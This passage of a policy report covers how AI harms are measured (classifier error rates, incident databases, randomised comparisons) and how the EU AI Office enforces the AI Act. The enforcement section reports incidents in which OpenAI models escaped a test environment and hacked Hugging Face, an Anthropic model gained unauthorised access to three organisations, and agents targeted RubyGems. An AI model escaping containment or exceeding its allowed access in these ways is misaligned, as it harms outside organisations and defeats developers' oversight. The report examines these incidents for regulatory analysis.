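| Alarms | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are correct. A company that sent help after every alarm would usually send it where it wasn't needed, and if it published the number of alarms as its estimate of real cases, it would overstate the problem about elevenfold.

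The true prevalence can still be recovered. If *f* is the share of conversations that set off an alarm, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

prevalence = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Here that is (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00094 / 0.94 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The correction works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. If the specificity were 98.95% instead of 99%, the same number of alarms would mean a prevalence of about 0.5 in 1,000, half the earlier estimate. Specialists would have to read about 150,000 ordinary conversations to estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points.

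It takes much less work for reviewers to read a random sample of the alarms. In 1,000 alarms they would find about 87 real cases. Allowing for chance, the classifier therefore correctly detects between 760 and 1,140 cases per million conversations, and dividing by the sensitivity gives a true number between 800 and 1,200. The company still needs a good estimate of the sensitivity, which is hard to get because only about 1 in 20,000 of the conversations that set off no alarm is a real case.

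Even specialists' judgments are an imperfect standard. Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. Warning signs can also be spread over many messages, as OpenAI has since acknowledged, so a classifier that judges each message separately will miss some of them.

Trends will also be hard to follow, because OpenAI expects to keep changing its definitions and tools and says later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI could solve much of this problem by running the old method alongside the new one for a few months after each change.

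### What incident counts leave out

People can report harm that never appears in a conversation log. Public databases collect such reports, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They explain that a raw count mixes three quantities:

reports = exposure × incident rate × chance of being reported.

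*Exposure* is the amount of use, and the incident rate is the number of harmful events per unit of use. If reports double while use triples, the incident rate has fallen to 2/3 of its old level. If journalists have also become twice as likely to report each incident, the rate has fallen to 2 / (3 × 2) = 1/3 of its old level. In both cases, a newspaper could truthfully say that reported AI incidents had doubled.

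The databases also differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). There is also no settled rule for whether one fault that harms a thousand people counts as one incident or a thousand. Other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so.

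Companies cannot rely on automatic detection alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share is probably higher for harm that happens away from the computer.

Mengesha and colleagues show how badly a count can mislead. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it, and used a language model to estimate how many conversations each entry represented. They estimated 2 conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts. The apparent increase in harm was therefore partly due to a company's decision to publish a statistic.

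Mengesha and colleagues then made a separate estimate from user numbers, surveys and OpenAI's figures. They estimated that conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number with a bad reply rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the probability that use rose while harm per use fell at 59%, and the probability that both rose at 10%. In the remaining cases the trends were too weak to classify.

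The estimate of 4 million bad replies is probably much too high. It uses results from OpenAI's tests, which deliberately used difficult conversations, and OpenAI says the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to every chatbot and to both years. The direction of the trend is more believable than the totals, because OpenAI tested its older and newer models on the same kind of material.

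### Phases of an outbreak

Public-health agencies often cannot count infections accurately during an epidemic because reports are incomplete, but they can still judge whether the disease is spreading or under control. Abraham and colleagues propose six similar phases for each type of AI incident.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
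| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and their rate is very low |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | The number of incidents grows faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because safeguards work |

A type of incident can return to an earlier phase if safeguards stop working. Each phase suggests a different response, from watching for more cases to audits and mandatory reporting.

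The researchers tested the idea on self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their cars' mileage every year. These records show how well the AI Incident Database, which is built from press reports, tracks the actual number of collisions.

It follows them very poorly. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers assigned a phase to each of 85 months from both sources, the results agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with an expected 9.7% by chance. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for chance:

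(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062.

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Companies reported at least one collision every month, but the database contained no incidents in more than half of the months.

The comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of the database, because newspapers report deaths but not minor scrapes, and because the database also included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under a driver's supervision. But press coverage is just as selective about every other kind of AI harm. The mileage records also suggested that collisions per mile were falling while the raw count stayed flat, although the decline was not statistically significant.

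Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide on the phase, with statistics as one input. To show that this is feasible, they read the incident reports themselves and worked out when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped. They already knew the history of the industry, so this is weak evidence that a panel could do the same as events unfolded.

They also studied 296 deepfake incidents, for which there are no official records for comparison. After they adjusted for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw count did. Such an early warning would be valuable, but they measured popularity by how many programmers had bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub, which does not show how many fakes people made. Their statistical rules classified the current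 phase as "endemic, mitigated". They changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside intervention had broadly reduced the risk. The change is defensible, but it shows how much the result depends on judgement.

For chatbots, press-based databases can show that a type of harm exists and how it comes about, but not whether it is becoming more common. This limitation is a good argument for legal duties to report incidents.

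### Comparing people with and without the model

Usage records and incident reports also don't show what would have happened without the model. A comparison group can show this, as in the experiment in which some ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks.

Suppose a health service adds a medicines chatbot to its website in half of its regions, which it chooses by lot. It then counts dangerous combinations per 10,000 patients who take several medicines. (The numbers are invented.)

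| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with the chatbot | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Regions without it | 50 | 60 | +10 |

Dangerous combinations of medicines have become more common where the chatbot is available, but they increased faster elsewhere, perhaps because doctors were prescribing more medicines. The chatbot seems to have prevented about six dangerous combinations per 10,000 patients. The true effect might be larger, because patients in the other regions can use ChatGPT, which makes the two groups more alike. Some patients will have taken a dangerous combination on the chatbot's advice, and an incident database would contain only those cases.

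Practitioners at the NIST workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies. One complained that an organisation could take months to approve even a study that was exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

Surveys are quicker and can cover every company's products at once. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from December 2025 in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. About 72% of them had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. Figures like these provide the data on exposure that incident databases lack.

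Surveys can miss harms because people forget what they asked a model, and those who believed a false answer may never learn that it was false. Surveys are also too small to measure rare injuries, since an injury that affects one person in 10,000 would affect about one respondent in a survey of 10,000. They work better for measuring common behaviors that can lead to harm, such as taking a medicine without checking the model's answer. Researchers need hospital records to measure the injuries themselves.

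### One risk, from baseline to check

The risk of wrong answers about combining medicines is a convenient example for showing how these sources fit together, because pharmacists can usually tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. The numbers in this example are invented.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts define four things before they collect data: who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For this risk, the question could be: among adults in the EU who ask a particular chatbot whether they can take two medicines together, how many take a dangerous combination each half-year because of a wrong answer?

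The indicator is the number of dangerous answers that people act on, per 100,000 questions. A classifier flags answers that may be dangerous, and pharmacists read a random sample of the flagged answers. Because waiting to see what happens would be unethical, the company immediately warns everyone who received an answer that a pharmacist judged dangerous and asks whether they have already taken the medicines.

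Before the company releases the next version of the model, it measures a baseline over six months. People ask 10 million such questions, 100 answers in every 100,000 are dangerous, and 30% of the people who receive a dangerous answer act on it. That makes 30 cases per 100,000 questions, or 3,000 in all. If the pharmacists read 5,000 alarms and about 260 people reply to the warnings, the margin of error is roughly a fifth, so the true rate is probably between 24 and 36 per 100,000.

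The company also needs a randomised comparison with people who ask a pharmacist instead. It would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect a difference between 2% and 3% in the share who take a dangerous combination for any reason. Unlike the indicator, this comparison would include the benefit of correct answers.

The company could follow the Code's schedule. Measure 7.6 requires an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. Measure 1.3 requires a review of the company's whole safety framework at least once a year.

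Some events should trigger an earlier review. The Code's examples include material changes in what the model can do or how people use it, a serious incident or near miss (even with a similar model from another company), and signs that earlier tests were misleading. For this risk, examples would be a new feature that reads photographs of pill boxes, a pharmacy chain building the model into its app, or a death after similar advice from a competitor's chatbot. If the company itself makes a change to the model that requires a new assessment, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

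The company decides in advance to act if the rate reaches 40 per 100,000 or the total reaches 4,000 in half a year. It needs both limits because the total can grow while the rate stays the same, and the rate can rise without the total rising if the service loses users. Somebody has to set these limits by deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for the chatbot's benefits, because statistics cannot determine where the limits should be.

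The new version comes out, and the next half-year brings these results.

| | Baseline | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 million | 15 million |
| Dangerous answers per 100,000 questions | 100 | 80 |
| Share that people act on | 30% | 50% |
| Dangerous answers acted on, per 100,000 questions | 30 | 40 |
| Total acted on | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The model has become more accurate, so a test of its answers would have shown improvement. But people trust it more and use it more often, and the harm has doubled, which now requires action under both limits.

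The company changes the chatbot so that it looks up every combination in an official database before it answers, and gives the change to a random half of users first. In that half the rate falls to 15 per 100,000, while in the other half it stays at 39. This comparison lets the company rule out that the rate fell because a news story about dangerous combinations made everyone more careful. If the rate stays at 15 once everyone has the change, the total will be 2,250 per half-year. The company should also check whether the chatbot now refuses harmless questions, and measure again six months later in case people have become less careful.

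OpenAI follows part of this cycle in its work on mental health. The company defines a type of harm, measures it, has outside experts review the definitions, changes the model and measures again. For severe symptoms such as psychosis, it estimated that an update had reduced undesired replies by 65% in real traffic. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model, and in automated tests the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. All three results show improvement, but they differ on its size because they come from different conversations and partly from comparisons with different older models. OpenAI's account gives no level of harm at which the company would have to act, and the company measured the model's replies instead of what happened to the people who read them.

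### What one company's records cannot cover

The cycle for medicines works only if the company can contact people who received a dangerous answer. This is impossible if the system deliberately hides their identities, as Clio does when it studies general trends. The company could instead recruit volunteers who agree to follow-up questions, but volunteers may be more careful than other users. Rao and colleagues add that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing their logs, even with someone who could match them to medical records.

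Evidence of harm can also be spread over several companies. A patient may ask one chatbot about taking two medicines together, dislike the answer, and try other chatbots until they get approval. Each company's records would contain only one unremarkable question. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar split among partner companies, cloud services and software developers, none of which has all the evidence. A public-health institute could combine the chatbot companies' figures, but only if the companies defined and counted dangerous answers the same way.

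When people download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, there may be no records of its use. Download figures are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a single student for an evening or a company's million customers for a year.

Surveys and hospital records do not have this gap, because they start with a person instead of a product. A hospital that treats someone for a dangerous combination of medicines could ask whether the advice came from a doctor, a website or a chatbot, and record the answer. Some patients would not remember, and few would know which model gave the advice. Even so, one extra question on an admission form would cover an open-weight model on a home computer as well as it covered ChatGPT.

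## Whether regulators and outsiders can check and enforce

Measurements of harm are of little use unless someone can demand them, check them and act on them. In 2023, when ChatGPT had far fewer users than it has now, Helberger and Diakopoulos feared that generative AI would bring the authorities more cases than they could handle.

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its first four months with them give some early evidence on whether that fear was justified.

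### What the AI Office can do

Providers' duties under the EU AI Act began a year before the EU AI Office could enforce them, and during that year the office could only ask for cooperation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's current powers as designed to be used in escalating steps. The law firm WSGR lists five powers, and 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai, cites the articles of the Act that grant them.

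| Power | Article |
|---|---|
| Request information and documents | 91 |
| Obtain access to a model and evaluate it | 92 |
| Require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk | 93 |
| In serious cases, have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 |
| Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed sum of €15 million is more than 3% of turnover, so the maximum fine for a small firm can be well above 3%.

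An evaluation is the office's only source of evidence prepared by someone other than the company. Article 92 allows an evaluation when the company's documents are insufficient or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, and the office may appoint independent experts to carry it out.

The AI Office prefers to avoid formal enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that technical talks with companies about compliance have been the office's main tool since 2025, and that it planned to continue them after August and use formal powers where talks were not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the office's approach before August very cooperative. He has seen these talks from the companies' side, as a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU. Talks take fewer staff than formal proceedings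 and can fix a problem sooner, but they leave outsiders with little to examine.

### Thirty-six people

The unit with these powers had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that the office's AI safety unit had about 40 people, as cited by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Both figures may well refer to the same unit.

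Around 30 models had crossed the AI Act's compute threshold by April 2025, or roughly one for each member of the unit's staff. If the median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is right and the unit does not grow, there will be between four and five models per staff member. A specialist could need weeks to properly read one company's safety report, including its scenarios, test results and reasons for leaving risks out.

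Headcount is a crude measure, because a few skilled evaluators with full access to a model may learn more than a large department that reads reports. A scientific panel advises the office, and Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, told a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The *New York Times* found that staff and budget constraints had hampered enforcement.

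The office has also opened three channels that could add to its work: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build on somebody else's model, and one for whistleblowers. To take an invented rate, if one in every 100,000 of the roughly 186 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function each month complained, the office would receive about 1,860 complaints a month, or about 50 for each of the 36 staff. Staff would have to read them all, even though most would probably fall outside the office's remit.

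Most of the Act's other rules depend on national authorities. Every member state had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025, along with a single point of contact for the public and other governments. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Some governments may have chosen an authority without completing the paperwork. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, but the authorities are supposed to be learning the job before then. A nurse who believes a hospital's software rejected her unfairly would take her case to one of these authorities, because the AI Office is mainly responsible for the underlying model.

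### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports that the office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their heavier duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the responsible member of the Commission, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary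 of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). By then the questions to the two American companies also concerned incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU learned of the attack from "a company blog post". An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during testing.

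Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the office sent these requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In November it asked for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

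Bloomberg's sources say formal proceedings may follow in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission says publicly that it is still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The questions published so far show what the office considers urgent. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the current risks lie mainly in cybersecurity. No reported question concerns factual error, overreliance or elections, although the general question about monitoring could cover all three. A small office has good reason to begin with a model that has already carried out a hack, but the same 36 people will also have to find time for the slower harms that worried Helberger and Diakopoulos.

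### Does the law cover a test that went wrong?

Lawyers disagree about whether the office can act on the summer's incidents (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both companies' models were being tested when they attacked outsiders.

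The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, then the company's flagship, so the office may find it easier to apply the Act to Sol than to a model OpenAI had never offered to anyone.

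If the companies' reading prevailed, the Act would be weakest before a model has customers. That is when supporters of capability thresholds most want it to work, because a model that can break out of a test is already dangerous.

### What companies have to tell the office

The office cannot see into a company's servers. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those about computing power and test results.

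| What the office needs to know | Who normally supplies it | How somebody else might check |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power went into training | The provider, when it notifies the Commission | Requests for records, rough outside estimates |
| Which risks the company considered | The provider, in its safety report | Questions about what is missing |
| What the tests found | The provider, in the same report | The office's own evaluation, or outside evaluators |
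| What went wrong | The provider, in an incident report | Victims, security researchers, whistleblowers |
| How people use the model | The provider, from its logs | Surveys, and researchers' data access for very large services |

An incident in May 2026 shows how this dependence can fail. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The company had not sent the AI Office a formal incident report, and it also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised forum.

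OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the office. Benifei's complaint therefore shows how little a legislator may know about such a report, not that the company hid the attack from the regulator. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly and reporting only the most serious cases.

A company's incentives also matter. Suppose that a provider with a maximum fine of €600 million expects the office to discover one unreported incident in ten, and to impose a tenth of the maximum when it does. The expected fine is

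0.1 × €60 million = €6 million,

which may be less than the report would cost in bad publicity, lost customers and further questions. (The probabilities are invented.) Raising the chance of discovery to one in two would increase the expected fine to €30 million without any change in the law. Whistleblowers and independent researchers can raise that chance at little cost to the office.

### When an incident must be reported

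Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories deadlines for their first report on an incident, unless circumstances are exceptional.

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
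| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The ten days start when the company learns that its model was involved. If a patient dies after following a chatbot's wrong answer about two medicines, they may never start, because the hospital and the family might not know about the conversation. The wrong registration deadline fits the rules even less well. It could make a hundred thousand voters miss an election without causing a death, an injury or a security breach, and the company would have to decide whether a mistaken date had infringed anyone's fundamental rights.

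*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future incidents. One reason for concern is that the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. A model that escapes from a test and is caught before it damages anything may have shown the same dangerous ability as one that goes on to cause damage.

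Some American states have imposed comparable duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

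Both laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. In California, for example, loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers some models that deceive their developers to evade controls. A chatbot that gives bad advice in millions of ordinary conversations would rarely fall into either category. California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for the companies concerned.

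### Researchers and evaluators

Outsiders can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to publish. EU law gives them two main routes, the Digital Services Act and the Code.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives *vetted researchers* access to internal data from very large platforms and search engines. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show, among other things, that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The project must help to understand systemic risks in the EU or to judge a company's measures against them. If the regulator approves, it asks the company for the data. The company has 15 days to request changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets. A separate rule gives a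 wider group of researchers access to data that is already public.

The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so Article 40 will apply to OpenAI from January 2027, when its other duties begin. A political scientist could then study how often ChatGPT's search function gave Estonian users a wrong registration deadline, and whether OpenAI's corrections worked. She could measure this from counts of answers by language and week, without reading anyone's conversations.

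The designation's limits apply here too. The same researcher could not use Article 40 to study a recruitment product that runs on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI might dispute her right to data on answers that ChatGPT generates without searching the web.

The Code provides for outside checks on the model itself. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or the company has searched publicly for evaluators and found none. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that last version because a refusal can hide an ability that someone else may later unlock.

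The companies also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or for publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

This removes much of the danger of a ban or a lawsuit that Bommasani's group described, for evaluators whom a company admits. It helps less with the choice of evaluators, because the company sets the admission criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate. Only companies that sign the Code make these promises, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. The Commission's August question about evaluators' access is therefore one of its more useful questions, because the answers would show whether "adequate" means, for example, two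 organisations with a week each or twenty with several months.

### How long a case takes

The AI Act has not yet led to a fine, but enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how quickly the Commission works. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X on 18 December 2023, sent its preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a fine of €120 million, the first under that law, on 5 December 2025, almost two years after it began. One of the three breaches was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, so some researchers who needed the data waited through two years of elections. When the Commission announced the fine, it was still investigating how X dealt with illegal content and disinformation, which are closer to societal risk than the breaches it had punished.

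The case over TikTok's Lite Rewards programme was much faster. The Commission opened it on 22 April 2024 and closed it 105 days later. This was probably mainly because TikTok gave in and made a binding commitment, and because the Commission only had to show that a risk assessment was missing. Proving that a feature has harmed civic debate would take far longer.

If the Commission opened a case against an AI company in January 2027 and the case lasted as long as the one against X, the decision would come near the end of 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a successor within three months. By the time of such a decision, hardly anyone would still use the model it concerned, though it could change how the company tests later models.

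The first information requests went out much faster than that, and the threat of escalation can get companies to answer before any fine. Euractiv explains that under the AI Act, a company that ignores a request first receives another and then risks a fine for not answering. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that this penalty does not depend on any other breach. The office can therefore fine a company for not answering without first proving that its model is dangerous.

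Regulators can also use general consumer law. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in almost any industry, so it does not need a definition of systemic risk or a figure for computing power. It may be able to act, for example, if a company tells customers that it monitors its models closely but its internal documents show otherwise.

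The FTC usually needs a misleading statement or substantial harm to consumers, so it normally acts afterwards, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. A company can also reduce its exposure by promising less. Consumer law is therefore better at holding companies to their safety claims than at making them look for risks they have never mentioned.

### A few providers or millions of uses

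Regulators can deal directly with the few companies that provide the models behind most products, so they do not have to inspect every conversation. This is the best answer to the concern that they would be overwhelmed.

Suppose that 20,000 employers in a country use AI to sort job applications, and that an inspector can examine 100 of them a year. The authority would need 200 inspectors to visit each employer annually. If all the employers' software runs on five models, and one of those models marks down career breaks, an order to a single provider could correct the fault for thousands of employers at once. (The numbers are invented.)

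The Commission evidently finds this persuasive. According to Marcelin, its November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus sought to extend the AI Office's oversight to AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, and to systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The same authority would then oversee a chatbot and its model when one provider made both.

Central oversight works best for faults that originate in the model. The provider may be unable to tell whether a hospital lets the software reject nurses automatically or has a manager read every application. An order to the provider also does little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A central authority's mistakes also affect many people. If the AI Office accepts a poor test of how a model treats career breaks, every employer using that model inherits the fault with official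 approval.

Even within the Commission, separate teams enforce the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers the Digital Services Act the main law for harms from ChatGPT's design and use, but thinks the AI Act is needed for the model itself. She recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments. Otherwise, one team could learn from OpenAI's safety report that a model invents dates in small languages, while the other assesses the risk to an election in Estonia without knowing this.

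Authorities can also check a random sample of employers. An inspectorate with 20 staff could examine 2,000 of the 20,000 each year and send its findings to the AI Office. If a tenth of the sample were rejecting people automatically, the estimated share for all employers would have a margin of error of little more than one percentage point. The national authorities could do this work, but most of them were still missing from the Commission's list in March. From December 2027 they will also need staff to read the assessments of effects on fundamental rights that certain organisations using high-risk systems will send them.
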